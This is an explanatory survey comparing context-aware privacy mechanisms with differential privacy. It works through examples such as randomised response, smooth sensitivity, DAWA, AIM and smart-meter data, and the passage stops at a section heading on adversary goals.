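# Context-aware privacy: fitting noise to the data's statistics and use, compared with differential privacy

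## Two ways to decide how much noise to add

Context-aware privacy is a family of methods for randomly altering personal data before release. The designer chooses the alterations using what they know about how common each value is, which values are sensitive, what the recipient will do with the data, and what a snooper would want to find out. Researchers usually compare these methods with differential privacy (DP), a mathematical standard that Cynthia Dwork and three other computer scientists introduced in 2006 and that requires no assumption about the distribution of the data. Both approaches use a privacy mechanism, a randomised rule that turns the original data, or a result computed from them, into what the data holder releases.

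Data holders turned to randomness because simpler protections kept failing. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) describes the best-known failure. In the mid-1990s a Massachusetts agency released the health records of state employees without names, addresses or social security numbers. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, set out to find the records of the governor, William Weld. For $20 she bought the voter roll of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which listed names with zip codes and birth dates. Six people in Cambridge had Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and only one lived in Weld's zip code, so Sweeney could identify his medical records.

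Publishing only averages can still reveal one person's data. Gluble, an imaginary company in the same chapter, has 25 employees and announces an average salary of $500,000. It then hires Rick and updates the figure to $505,000. Anyone can now compute 26 × 505,000 − 25 × 500,000 and learn that Rick earns $630,000. Adding a random error of about $10,000 to each average would typically throw that calculation off by hundreds of thousands of dollars, but leave the averages accurate to within a few per cent. The hard part is deciding how large the error should be.

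### The parts of the problem

Suppose a household has a smart electricity meter. The grid operator wants the readings so it can forecast demand. But consumption drops when nobody is home, so a burglar with the same readings could work out when the house is empty.

Huang, Kairouz and colleagues (2017) name the parts of this problem in *Context-Aware Generative Adversarial Privacy*. The readings are the public variable, X, where "public" means only that the household is willing to release them in some form. Whether anyone is home is the private variable, Y, which nobody intends to release but which correlates with X. The mechanism produces an altered reading, X̂. Distortion measures how far X̂ is from X, and it stands in for the usefulness that the operator loses. The adversary is anyone who tries to infer Y from X̂. Releasing random numbers unrelated to the readings would keep every adversary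 from learning anything about Y, but the numbers would be worthless to the operator, so the mechanism has to limit both distortion and what the adversary can infer.

### Differential privacy

The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A mechanism M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

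The probabilities here come entirely from the mechanism's randomness. D and D′ can be swapped, so the bound holds in both directions. At ε = 0, the output has the same distribution whatever the data, which makes it perfectly private but useless. One person's record can make an output at most 11% more likely at ε = 0.1, 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at ε = 10. Many practical systems satisfy a looser version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side as a margin of error. Designers usually keep δ well below one divided by the number of people in the data.

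This inequality limits only what others learn about a person because that person's record was in the data. They can still learn about the person from general facts about the population. Suppose Rick smokes and takes part in an early study of smoking and cancer. The study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, and Rick's insurer raises the premium. This harms Rick, but as Fioretto and colleagues point out, the study would have reached the same finding without Rick, so differential privacy does not count the harm as a breach.

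To meet the definition for a numerical result f, such as a count or an average, the designer first works out its sensitivity Δf, which is the most that f can change when one record changes. For a count, Δf is 1. For the average age of n people aged 0 to 100, it is 100/n. The Laplace mechanism then releases f(D) plus a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and sharply peaked, with density (1/2b)·e^(−|z|/b) at z. The scale b is Δf/ε. The density of an output r is therefore proportional to e^(−ε|r − f(D)|/Δf). Changing one record moves f(D) by at most Δf, so it changes the exponent by at most ε and the density by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

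With 10,000 people and ε = 0.5, the average age has sensitivity 0.01 and needs noise of scale 0.02. The published average will be within 0.06 years of the true one in 95% of releases, so the guarantee causes little loss of accuracy. If a statistics office publishes a table of counts by age group, gender and region at the same ε, each cell gets noise of scale 2 and is off by 2 people on average, whatever its size. That error is negligible in a cell of 40,000 people but is half the count in a cell of four.

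Both examples presuppose someone trustworthy who holds the raw data and adds the noise at the end. Local differential privacy (LDP) drops that presupposition. Each person's device randomises its own value before sending it, and the requirement becomes

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

for any two values x and x′ that the person might have had.

The oldest mechanism of this kind is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, decades before the definition, for surveying people about things they would rather not admit. The respondent flips a coin in secret. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A person whose true answer is "yes" therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4, and a person whose true answer is "no" says "yes" with probability 1/4, so either true answer is reversed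 with probability 1/4. The ratio of 3/4 to 1/4 is 3, so the procedure satisfies local differential privacy with ε = ln 3, about 1.1.

The surveyor can still estimate the total. If 400 of 1,000 people say "yes", the best estimate of the true number is 300, because 3/4 of 300 plus 1/4 of 700 makes 400. But the estimate is less precise. The randomisation alone gives it a standard error of about 27 people, compared with about 1.3 if a trusted curator collected honest answers and added Laplace noise to the count with the same ε = ln 3.

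Randomised response also shows what the bound means for an adversary who sees a respondent's answer. If the adversary thought there was a 50% chance that the true answer was "yes", then seeing a "yes" should raise that to 75%. An adversary who started at 10% should move to 25%. In both cases the odds triple, and they can never more than triple, whatever the adversary believed beforehand and however much computing power they have.

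Much of the definition's appeal comes from two further properties, composition and post-processing. By composition, releasing the outputs of two mechanisms with parameters ε₁ and ε₂ on the same data is (ε₁ + ε₂)-differentially private, so a data holder can keep a running total of ε. By post-processing, further computation on a differentially private output can't weaken its guarantee, as long as it doesn't use the raw data again.

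### Context-free and context-aware

Huang and colleagues call differential privacy context-free. Its guarantee depends only on the mechanism and holds for the worst possible data distribution and adversary. A context-aware guarantee also depends on stated assumptions, such as that the pairs (X, Y) follow a certain distribution or that the adversary wants only Y. These assumptions let the designer add noise only where it helps protect privacy.

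In a hypothetical example, a meter reports each evening whether the lights are on and whether the fridge compressor is running. Someone is home on half of all evenings. The lights are on for 90% of evenings when someone is home and 10% when nobody is. The compressor runs half the time, whether or not anyone is home. An adversary who sees the raw report and guesses "home" whenever the lights are on will be right 90% of the time.

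A simple way to give the whole report local differential privacy with ε = ln 3 is to give each entry half of that ε, since the two values add up under composition. The device then flips each entry with probability 1/(1 + √3), about 0.37. The adversary is right 61% of the time, down from 90%, and on average 0.73 of the two entries are wrong. A designer who knows that the compressor is unrelated to occupancy can flip the lights entry with the same probability and leave the compressor entry unchanged. The adversary is still right 61% of the time, but the average number of wrong entries falls by half.

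The second design does not satisfy local differential privacy for any finite ε, because its output reveals with certainty whether the compressor was running. This is a defect if anyone minds revealing that, or if the compressor's activity is related to whether someone is home. People at home open the fridge door, which lets in warm air and makes the compressor run. If the assumption that the compressor is irrelevant is wrong, the context-aware design leaks more than its designer calculated, while the context-free design still protects the household. This is the main argument for making no assumptions.

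The knowledge that a context-aware mechanism can draw on comes in four kinds:

- The data distribution, also called the prior: how often each reading occurs, and how readings go together with occupancy. A designer who lacks it may be able to estimate it or work from samples, as in PAC privacy, which fits the noise to how much a computation's result varies.
- Which values are sensitive. An empty house may need hiding while an occupied one does not. Plain local differential privacy treats every pair of values alike.
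- The intended use. An operator who needs only the evening peak loses nothing if the mechanism scrambles the small hours.
- The adversary's aim. Huang and colleagues distinguish an adversary who makes a single best guess at Y, one who refines a belief about it, and one who might be after any function of the data. Each calls for a different measure of leakage.

"Context" here means the data's statistics and use. It is unrelated to contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy consists of information flows that fit the norms of the setting they come from.

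Data holders seldom have the first kind of knowledge, the joint distribution of X and Y. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, and their proposal, generative adversarial privacy (GAP), learns the mechanism from the dataset by training it against a simulated adversary.

### Why people looked for alternatives

The main argument against differential privacy in 2017 was that it required too much noise. Huang and colleagues noted that estimating a histogram under local differential privacy increases the number of people needed by a factor proportional to the number of possible values, which is prohibitive when those values are the words in a dictionary. They said such results had made deployment with a reasonable ε "practically impossible", and cited a report that Apple had settled for unacceptably large values of ε. They were promoting an alternative, and later deployments only partly support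 their claim.

The privacy blogger Ted, in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, has collected the parameters that organisations publish. A selection:

| Deployment | Who adds the noise | ε of the DP or LDP guarantee | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, US broadband coverage | curator | 0.2 | one user |
| Wikimedia, page views since February 2023 | curator | 0.72 | one user's day |
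| Microsoft, app use in Windows | each device | 1.67 | six hours of one user's data |
| Google, Covid-19 mobility reports | curator | 2.64 | one user's day |
| Apple, emoji suggestions | each device | 4 | one user's day |
| OhmConnect, smart-meter data | curator | 4.72 | one user |
| Israel's Ministry of Health, live births | curator | 9.98 | one birth |
| Apple, new words typed | each device | 16 | one user's day |
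| LinkedIn, audience statistics | curator | 34.9 | one user, per month and per analyst |

The low values of ε in the table refute "practically impossible", at least for broad counts with a trusted curator. But with ε = 16, the definition allows one day's typing to shift an adversary's odds by a factor of nearly nine million, and for two days, ε is 32. A bound that loose is almost uninformative by itself about what an adversary can learn, and it may overstate the danger. Apple also strips identifiers from the reports and shuffles them, which Ted presumes would give a tighter guarantee against anyone who sees only the pooled data. In Google's method for discovering new words on its Gboard keyboard, for example, ε is 10 for the data that leaves the phone and 0.32, with a tiny δ, for the aggregate.

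Comparing rows is also risky because a small ε per day can add up to more than a larger ε per month. Even the ε in a single row can be miscalculated. OhmConnect's technical paper gave its smart-meter project an ε of 0.843 by multiplying the original 6.8 by the fraction of records sampled, 0.124. Sampling does strengthen the guarantee, but the correct formula is ln(1 + 0.124·(e^6.8 − 1)), which gives 4.72. If the theorem behind that formula doesn't cover the project's stratified sampling, Ted adds, the right figure is the original 6.8.

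Nobody has settled what a reasonable ε is. In Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database*, Dwork calls the choice to deploy differential privacy a policy decision rather than a technical one. She says general audiences still always ask first how to choose ε. The article announces a public registry where organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and Korea's national statistics office, report their deployments so that others can compare them. The registry's research prototype held 21 deployments, according to OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry*. The US standards agency NIST issued guidelines for evaluating differential privacy claims in 2025, and describes the technology as relatively mature but short of standards.

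The most prominent deployment of differential privacy was in the 2020 US census, but the Census Bureau may no longer add noise to its statistics. For that census, the bureau left the state population totals exact and added differentially private noise to the detailed tables that states use to draw voting districts. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that early tests made many data users fear the figures would be unusable, and that Alabama sued to block the method. The case was eventually dropped, and states across the country drew their maps from the noisy data. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an administrative order in effect since 4 June 2026, forbids noise in any statistical product of the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies may still coarsen their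 figures by rounding or grouping them and, as a last resort, withhold them.

Data already published will stay as they are, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). The bureau plans to complete the change for the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey, by 2029, and to show a trial product for the 2030 census in mid-2027. John Abowd, the bureau's former chief scientist, who led its adoption of differential privacy, told the US broadcaster NPR in a report carried by Michigan Public that coarsening alone is "guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically". He said most political mapmakers would probably find the resulting data unusable.

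Coarsening can also fail to protect privacy when the same person appears in two tables. Fioretto and colleagues construct an example with one table from a state employer and one from a credit-advice firm, each coarsened so that every row shares its age band and partial zip code with at least three others. Someone who knows that an employee called Marcia appears in both can learn that her credit score is 613, because it is the only score the two tables share within her group. Coarsening has no counterpart to differential privacy's composition rule, which covers this situation. The order rules out context-aware noise too, because it bans all random noise, however well fitted to the data.

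## Using context without leaving differential privacy

The smart-meter design that randomises only the lights entry does not satisfy local differential privacy, but it keeps part of the guarantee. If two reports agree about the compressor and differ only about the lights, an adversary who sees the output can learn only a limited amount about which was true. A designer can make this guarantee precise by choosing a separate bound for each pair of values.

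Acharya, Bonawitz and colleagues (2019), in *Context-Aware Local Differential Privacy*, define a guarantee of this kind. The designer fills in a table E with a number ε(x, x′), zero or larger, for every ordered pair of values. A mechanism M satisfies context-aware LDP with table E if, for all values x and x′ and every set S of outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

If every entry is the same, the definition is ordinary local differential privacy (LDP). An infinite entry gives that pair no protection in that direction. In the smart-meter design, the entry is (ln 3)/2, about 0.55, for two reports that differ only in the lights, and infinite for two reports that differ in the compressor.

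The guarantee assumes nothing about the data distribution. Seeing the output can multiply an adversary's prior odds of x against x′ by at most e^(ε(x, x′)), whatever those odds were. The post-processing and composition properties still hold, and under composition the tables add entry by entry. The designer's only assumption is about which pairs need protecting. If that assumption is wrong, as it would be if the compressor revealed occupancy, the mechanism leaks the secret while still satisfying its guarantee, because the table didn't cover those pairs.

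### When only one answer is sensitive

The two directions of a pair can have different bounds. In a survey about drug use, people who have never used drugs may not mind if the surveyor finds that out, so only "yes" needs protecting. Let a limit how strongly any output can point towards a true "no", and let b limit how strongly it can point towards a true "yes". Acharya and colleagues prove that the best mechanism for two values works like this:

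- A person whose true answer is "yes" says "yes" with probability e^b(1 − e^(−a)) / (e^b − e^(−a)).
- A person whose true answer is "no" says "no" with probability (e^b − 1) / (e^b − e^(−a)).

It is the best by every measure of usefulness that further processing of the output cannot increase, including the surveyor's worst-case error.

With a = b = ln 3, both probabilities are 3/4, which is Warner's coin-flipping procedure. If "no" needs no protection, a is infinite. People whose true answer is "yes" then always say so, and the others say "yes" with probability e^(−b), which is 1/3 when b = ln 3. Mangat had already proposed this procedure as an improvement on Warner's. A "no" now proves that the person hasn't used drugs, but a "yes" still at most triples the odds that they have, because people who haven't used them say "yes" a third of the time.

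The surveyor gets a more accurate estimate in return. If 300 of 1,000 respondents have used drugs, the randomisation alone gives Mangat's procedure a standard error of about 19 people, compared with 27 for Warner's at the same ε. Warner's procedure would need about twice as many respondents to match that accuracy.

### When there are many possible values

With more than two values, the best mechanism may have no simple description that covers every table E. A designer could always run ordinary LDP with ε set to the smallest entry in the table, but would then gain nothing from the context. Acharya and colleagues therefore study two kinds of table that suit common applications.

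The high-low model is for data such as web addresses, where a few values are sensitive and most are not. It sets ε(x, x′) to ε for every other value x′ when x is sensitive, and to infinity when x is not. No output can then be strong evidence for a sensitive value, but an output may reveal that someone has a non-sensitive one.

The block-structured model is for data such as locations. The designer divides the values into blocks, for instance one per city, and sets ε(x, x′) = ε within a block and infinity between blocks. The report reveals a person's city and hides where in the city they are.

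To compare these models with ordinary LDP, suppose a collector wants to estimate how common each of k values is. The collector wants the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true proportions, to be below α. The table shows how many people must take part, leaving out constant factors, for ε up to about 1. The last column uses k = 10,000, ε = 1 and α = 0.1.

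| Guarantee | People needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | k/α² | 1 million |
| High-low, with s sensitive values | s²/(α²ε²) + k/(α²ε) | 2 million (s = 100) |
| Block-structured, with m equal blocks | k²/(mα²ε²) | 100 million (m = 100) |
| Ordinary LDP | k²/(α²ε²) | 10 billion |

The missing constants make the absolute numbers unreliable, but the ratios show why the choice matters. Ordinary LDP would require more people than there are on Earth. If only 100 of the 10,000 values are sensitive, the number of people required is close to the number needed with no privacy at all. Acharya and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds, so no mechanism can improve on these rates.

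Their high-low mechanism is easiest to follow with ε = ln 3. The designer creates a pool of meaningless codes and assigns half of the pool to each sensitive website, choosing the halves so that any two share half their codes. Someone who visited a sensitive site sends a random code, which comes from that site's half with probability 3/4. Someone who visited an ordinary site names it with probability 1/2 and otherwise sends a code drawn evenly from the whole pool. A visitor to a sensitive site is therefore at most three times as likely to send any given code as a visitor to any other site. The collector estimates a sensitive site's popularity from how often the codes in its half arrive.

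Acharya and colleagues tested the block-structured model on about 3.7 million check-ins from Gowalla, a location-sharing service, mostly in the continental US. They rounded the coordinates to a grid of 43,750 cells and estimated the share of check-ins in each cell. Ordinary local differential privacy had an error of 0.591 on a scale from 0 to 1, so its estimates were close to useless. The error fell to 0.298 with 35 blocks and to 0.082 with 1,750 blocks.

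The improvement comes from revealing more. With 35 blocks, each report reveals which block the person was in, an area of 5 degrees of latitude by 10 of longitude. With 1,750 blocks, each block is one degree by one, and the mechanism hides only which of its 25 cells the person was in. That may be fine for someone in the middle of a large city, but it is worse for someone whose block contains a single town, and a uniform grid doesn't account for the difference. The researchers acknowledge that blocks of varying shape would reflect real cities better.

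### Letting the bound grow with distance

Blocks have sharp edges. Two neighbours on either side of a boundary get no protection from each other's location, while two people at opposite ends of a block get the full bound. Metric differential privacy avoids this by making the bound proportional to the distance d(x, x′) between the two values:

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) = y] for every output y.

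This is context-aware LDP whose table entries are ε·d(x, x′). For locations, ε is a rate per kilometre. At ε = 0.5 per kilometre, a report can shift an adversary's odds between two places 1 km apart by a factor of at most 1.65, and between two places 5 km apart by a factor of at most about 12. An adversary may learn which part of the city someone is in, but not which street.

Many mechanisms satisfy the definition, and some distort the data in less harmful ways than others. Chen, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Context-Aware Metric Differential Privacy for Vehicle Trajectory Data*, consider a driver who asks a service for the nearest petrol station. Suppose the car reports a false location south-west of its true one. If the car is driving south-west, this does little harm, because the car will soon be near the reported location. If it is driving north-east, the service will misjudge the distance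 badly. A mechanism that uses only the current position must treat both cases alike.

Their mechanism also uses the car's recent positions. It solves a linear programme, an optimisation problem with a linear goal and linear constraints, to find the probability of reporting each location y given the current position x and the history v. The programme minimises the average error in travel distance, subject to the constraints that the probabilities for each x and v sum to one and that the privacy bound holds for all pairs of nearby possibilities. The report can leak the history because it depends on it, so the bound has to cover both the current position and the history. The bound uses an extended distance, which is the distance between current positions plus a weighted sum of the distances between past positions.

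The linear programme uses statistics about how drivers in the city usually move, but only in its objective. If these statistics are wrong, the reports become less useful, but the privacy bound still holds because the constraints don't depend on the statistics.

Using a long history would make the programme too large to solve, so Chen and colleagues keep only the past positions that help to predict the current one. Two past positions were nearly always enough in taxi data from Rome and Porto. They sampled 500 trajectories from each city and measured the error in travel distance. In their summary, they say this error fell by at least 15.6% in Rome and 4.9% in Porto compared with earlier methods. That doesn't quite match their more detailed results, which show a reduction of 13–17% in both cities against the closest method that ignores history. The test trajectories may also overlap with the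 data they used to decide how much history matters.

A more basic problem is that the compared mechanisms have the same ε but protect different things, as Chen and colleagues warn. The older methods protect a single location, and the new one protects a location together with its history. Suppose an adversary is weighing two possible tracks for the car, with current positions 2 km apart and previous positions also 2 km apart. At ε = 0.5 per kilometre, a method that ignores history can shift the odds by a factor of at most e^1, or about 2.7. If past positions have a weight of one half, the extended distance is 3 km, and the context-aware method can shift the odds by a factor of up to e^1.5, or about 4.5. Any mechanism that meets the older bound also meets the new one, but the reverse isn't true. Some of the reduction in error may therefore come from the looser bound rather than from better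 use of context.

### Fitting the noise to the dataset

The mechanisms above gain accuracy by changing which values the guarantee protects and how strongly. A trusted curator can instead keep ordinary differential privacy and look for datasets that need less noise.

Some results have a high sensitivity only because of datasets that hardly ever occur. For example, in the worst case, changing one record moves the median of values between 0 and 100 from 0 to 100. Its sensitivity is therefore 100, and the Laplace mechanism adds noise of scale 100/ε, which makes the answer useless. But in a typical dataset with thousands of people, many values lie close to the median, so changing one record barely moves it.

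*Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2011) defines local sensitivity (LS) as the most that a result can change when one record of the actual dataset changes. For the median of an odd number of values, it is the larger of the gaps between the median and the values on either side of it in sorted order. The obvious idea is to add noise of scale LS/ε instead of scaling the noise to the worst case.

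That idea fails because the amount of noise can reveal a change in one person's record. Suppose five people have the values {0, 0, 0, 0, 100}. The median is 0, and changing any single record leaves it at 0, so the local sensitivity is 0. The curator adds no noise and publishes exactly 0. If one person's value changes from 0 to 100, the data become {0, 0, 0, 100, 100}. The median is still 0, but changing one more record could move it to 100, so the local sensitivity is 100. The curator now publishes 0 plus noise of scale 100/ε, which will almost never be exactly 0.

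An adversary who knows the other four values can work out the fifth. It is 0 if the published median is exactly 0, and 100 otherwise. The two datasets differ in one record, but an output other than 0 has probability zero for one and probability one for the other. No finite ε satisfies differential privacy here, even with a small δ. The true median is the same in both cases, so the leak comes entirely from the amount of noise.

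### Smooth sensitivity

The repair is to let the noise vary with the dataset, but only slowly. Nissim and colleagues require a noise level S(D) with two properties. It must never be smaller than the local sensitivity of D, and changing one record must never alter it by more than a factor e^β, for some small β. The smallest function with both properties is the smooth sensitivity:

S*(D) is the maximum of LS(D′) · e^(−β·k) over all datasets D′, where k is the number of records in which D and D′ differ.

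Each possible dataset therefore contributes its local sensitivity, reduced according to how many records would have to change to reach it. The dataset {0, 0, 0, 0, 100} is one change away from a dataset with local sensitivity 100, so its smooth sensitivity is 100·e^(−β). The smooth sensitivity of {0, 0, 0, 100, 100} is 100. The two noise levels are now almost the same, and an adversary can't use them to tell the datasets apart.

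To get (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the curator sets β = ε/(2 ln(2/δ)) and adds Laplace noise of scale 2S*(D)/ε. With ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, β is about 0.034. The five-person datasets then get noise of scale 193 and 200, which is worse than the ordinary Laplace mechanism's 100. This is unavoidable in such a small group because one person can move the median a long way.

The benefit appears in larger datasets. Suppose 10,001 people have values spread evenly from 0 to 100, so that neighbouring values are 0.01 apart. Moving the median into a wide gap would require changing many records, and the discount gives such datasets almost no weight. The smooth sensitivity is about 0.11, and the noise has a scale of 0.22 instead of 100, which is small enough for the published median to be useful. The guarantee still holds for every possible dataset, so a less even spread of values would reduce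 accuracy without weakening privacy.

With Laplace noise, this method requires a small δ. The probability density of Laplace noise falls exponentially with distance from zero, so even a slight difference in noise scale between two datasets produces a large ratio of probabilities far into the tails. The δ covers those rare outputs. To avoid it, the curator must use noise with heavier tails, which produces large errors more often. Hladík and Tětek have since designed a noise distribution for this purpose, called PolyPlace, which approaches the Laplace distribution as one of its parameters goes to zero.

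Smooth sensitivity can also be hard to compute. For the median it takes little longer than sorting the data, but for some functions the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists believe none exists. Nissim and colleagues offer a way round this called sample and aggregate. The curator runs the computation on many small random samples and releases a kind of centre of the results. If the samples mostly agree, one person has little influence and the noise can be small. (PAC privacy, by contrast, sets the noise from the distribution of possible datasets and not from the one that the curator happens to hold.)

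### Paying to learn the shape of the data

The curator can treat the data's shape as private too, instead of working out how far the noise level may vary. The curator uses part of ε to estimate the shape with added noise, and the rest to measure the data in a way that suits that shape. By composition, the total ε is the sum of the amounts used in the two steps.

Li, Hay and colleagues (2014), in *A Data- and Workload-Aware Algorithm for Range Queries Under Differential Privacy*, do this for tables of counts. Their algorithm, DAWA, merges neighbouring cells with similar counts, adds noise to the total of each group, and divides the noisy total equally among the group's cells. Their example has ten cells:

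2, 3, 8, 1, 0, 2, 0, 4, 2, 4.

DAWA might form four groups: the first two cells, the third alone, the next four, and the last three. The true totals are 5, 8, 3 and 10. Adding noise might change these to 6.3, 7.1, 3.6 and 8.4. Each noisy total is then divided evenly among the cells in its group, so the published cells would be 3.15 twice, 7.1 once, 0.9 four times and 2.8 three times.

Larger groups reduce the error from noise because fewer totals need it, but they add error by hiding real differences between cells. Which effect is larger depends on how much of ε is left for the totals. The table gives an upper limit on the expected error, summed over the ten cells, for three ways to group them.

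| ε for the totals | Ten separate cells | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10.7 | 18.2 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 14.7 | 19.2 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 46.7 | 27.2 |

Grouping doesn't help at ε = 1 because the noise is so small, but at ε = 0.1 the noise is so large that the best choice is to publish the overall average ten times.

The choice of groups depends on the data, so it can leak information just as the noise level did for the median. DAWA adds noise to the estimated cost of every possible group and then picks the combination with the lowest noisy total. It keeps the noisy costs secret and passes on only the winning combination. Li and colleagues prove that this needs far less noise than publishing all the costs. In their experiments, they use a quarter of ε to choose the groups and three quarters to measure the totals. DAWA also adapts to the workload, the set of questions the analyst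 intends to ask, by measuring more precisely the totals that affect the most answers.

Whether this helps depends on the data. Li and colleagues compared DAWA with six other methods on seven datasets, each with 4,096 cells, with ε between 0.01 and 0.5. One dataset, a record of network connections, is so uniform that 22 groups describe it best. At ε = 0.01, DAWA's error there was less than a tenth of the error of Privelet, the best method that adds the same noise whatever the data. On the two least uniform datasets, the best grouping had around 2,000 groups, so the quarter of ε that DAWA used to find it was mostly wasted, and DAWA's error was up to 22% higher than the best rival's.

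A possible loss of 22% is small next to a possible tenfold gain, but earlier methods of this kind could lose much more relative to what they could gain. One of them, MWEM, had less than a third of Privelet's error on the network data at ε = 0.1 but nearly four times its error on a citation network. This variation is a problem because a curator usually has to choose the method before looking at the data, since a choice based on the data would itself leak information.

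### Synthetic data

The same approach works for whole datasets. Many data holders want to publish synthetic data, made-up records with the same statistical patterns as the real ones, because analysts can use synthetic data with their existing tools. No private method can preserve every pattern accurately, so the designer must decide which ones matter.

*AIM* (McKenna, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) presents a mechanism that makes this decision step by step. The mechanism describes the data through marginals, which are tables of counts for a few attributes at a time, such as age by occupation. Each person adds one to exactly one cell of a marginal, so measuring the whole table uses no more of the privacy budget than measuring a single cell.

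The analyst first lists the marginals of interest. AIM measures each attribute separately, with noise, and builds a rough model that treats the attributes as unrelated. It then repeats the following steps until the budget runs out:

1. Score each candidate marginal by how much measuring it should improve the model.
2. Pick one at random, with a strong preference for high scores.
3. Measure that marginal with Gaussian noise.
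4. Refit the model to all the measurements so far.

At the end, AIM generates records from the model.

A marginal's score is the model's current error on it minus the error that the noise would cause, with the difference multiplied by a weight for how relevant the marginal is to the analyst. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 per cell, it would cause a total error of about 800 in a marginal with 100 cells. If the model is currently off by 2,000 on that marginal, measuring it should remove about 1,200 of the error. In a marginal with 1,000 cells, the noise would cause an error of about 8,000, so if the model is off by 5,000, measuring the marginal would increase the error. As with DAWA, a smaller budget leads to coarser measurements.

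Picking at random in the second step keeps the selection private. *Bounding the Excess Risk for Linear Models* (2024) points out that the ideal choice of marginals can itself leak information. AIM uses 10% of its privacy budget to select marginals and 90% to measure them, because a score summarises a whole table and can tolerate more noise than the individual counts.

In McKenna and colleagues' experiments, AIM's error was on average 1.6 times lower than that of the next best mechanism, and up to 5.7 times lower. They also found that several earlier mechanisms tailored to the analyst's questions did no better on those questions than mechanisms that ignored them. One of these, RAP, adapts to both the data and the questions, but it didn't consistently beat a baseline that measures each attribute separately and ignores how they're related. Using context badly can waste as much of the privacy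 budget as it saves. More recently, *PRISMA* (2026), which generates synthetic data from car sensors, uses AIM because AIM performed best in an evaluation called TABBENCH.

### Adding rules from outside the data

DAWA and AIM use part of the privacy budget to get information about the data. A designer can add facts that are already public without using any of the budget. For example, if medical guidelines forbid prescribing two drugs together, the designer can build that rule into a generator of synthetic patients, as long as the rule comes from the guidelines and not from the real patients' records.

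*Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation Using Context-Aware GANs* (Kotal and Joshi, 2025) proposes ContextGAN, which uses context while keeping differential privacy. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), two neural networks are trained against each other: a generator makes up records, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. ContextGAN adds a constraint matrix, which marks each combination of attribute values as valid or invalid and is meant to penalise the generator for invalid records. Only the discriminator sees the real data, and its training includes the noise needed for differential privacy. By post-processing, the generator's output is then differentially private too.

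The published formulas do not show how the rules would take effect. The penalty appears in the discriminator's training objective but not in the generator's. Its value depends on the synthetic record, which the discriminator cannot adjust, so it does not affect how the discriminator learns. The software may differ from the formulas, but Kotal and Joshi don't report how often the synthetic records break a rule, which would show whether the rules take effect.

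The ContextGAN paper reports attacks on synthetic versions of six public datasets about health, network security and credit. In a membership inference attack, an adversary guesses whether a certain person's record was in the training data. Against ContextGAN, the guesses were close to chance: 50% were right, or 54% if the adversary could inspect the model. Against CTGAN, a widely used generator without differential privacy, the corresponding figures were 87% and 83%, respectively. In an attribute inference attack, where the adversary guesses a hidden attribute from the others, accuracy was 25% for ContextGAN and 65% for CTGAN.

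Most of that difference probably comes from differential privacy and not from the rules, because PATE-GAN, which is differentially private but has no rules, held attribute inference to 26%. ContextGAN's records were much closer to the real data than PATE-GAN's, with an average distance of 0.12 against 1.25, and even slightly closer than CTGAN's, at 0.14. But Kotal and Joshi do not state the ε of their guarantee, so readers cannot tell whether ContextGAN made better use of the same privacy budget or simply added less noise. They leave a comparison with MST, which like AIM is a method based on marginals, to future work. That comparison matters because earlier research had found that published GAN-based methods rarely beat simple baselines. McKenna and colleagues cited this finding when explaining why they left GANs out of their own tests.

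## Average leakage and the best mechanism for a known distribution

AIM, DAWA and context-aware LDP use context to reduce error, but their guarantees hold whatever the data distribution is. Information theorists have gone further and built the distribution into the guarantee. They assume that the designer knows the joint distribution of the public variable X and the private variable Y, meaning how often each pair of values occurs. The designer then looks for the mechanism that solves this problem:

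minimise the leakage about Y from X̂, subject to E[d(X, X̂)] ≤ D.

Here d is the distortion of a single release, E is the average over the data and the mechanism's randomness, and D is the most distortion the recipient will accept. A designer who knows the distribution can calculate the leakage exactly and find the best mechanism. A designer with only samples must learn the mechanism from them, but the exact solution shows the most protection they could achieve.

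### Where the problem came from

The approach grew out of rate-distortion theory, the study of how far a sender can compress data when the recipient tolerates some error. In *Utility-Privacy Tradeoff in Databases*, Sankar, Rajagopalan and Poor (2011) applied it to databases whose rows are independent draws from a known distribution. In their scheme, the publisher prepares a list of altered databases in advance and releases one that lies within the permitted distortion of the real one. They measured privacy by equivocation, the uncertainty about the private attributes that remains after the release.

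Their schemes alter rare values the most. A record of someone older than a hundred reveals a lot about that person, so the publisher has to suppress it or distort it heavily. A common value reveals little that an adversary couldn't have guessed, so it needs only a small change. Sankar and colleagues also distinguish mechanisms that use the private attribute as input, which a hospital might be able to do, from mechanisms that use only the public attributes.

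du Pin Calmon and Fawaz (2012), in *Privacy Against Statistical Inference*, put the adversary at the centre of the problem. Their adversary holds a belief about Y and pays a cost that depends on how wrong the belief is. Before the release, the adversary chooses the belief with the lowest expected cost. After seeing X̂, they choose again. The leakage is the average fall in cost, so each cost function describes a different adversary and gives a different measure of leakage.

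### What the adversary wants

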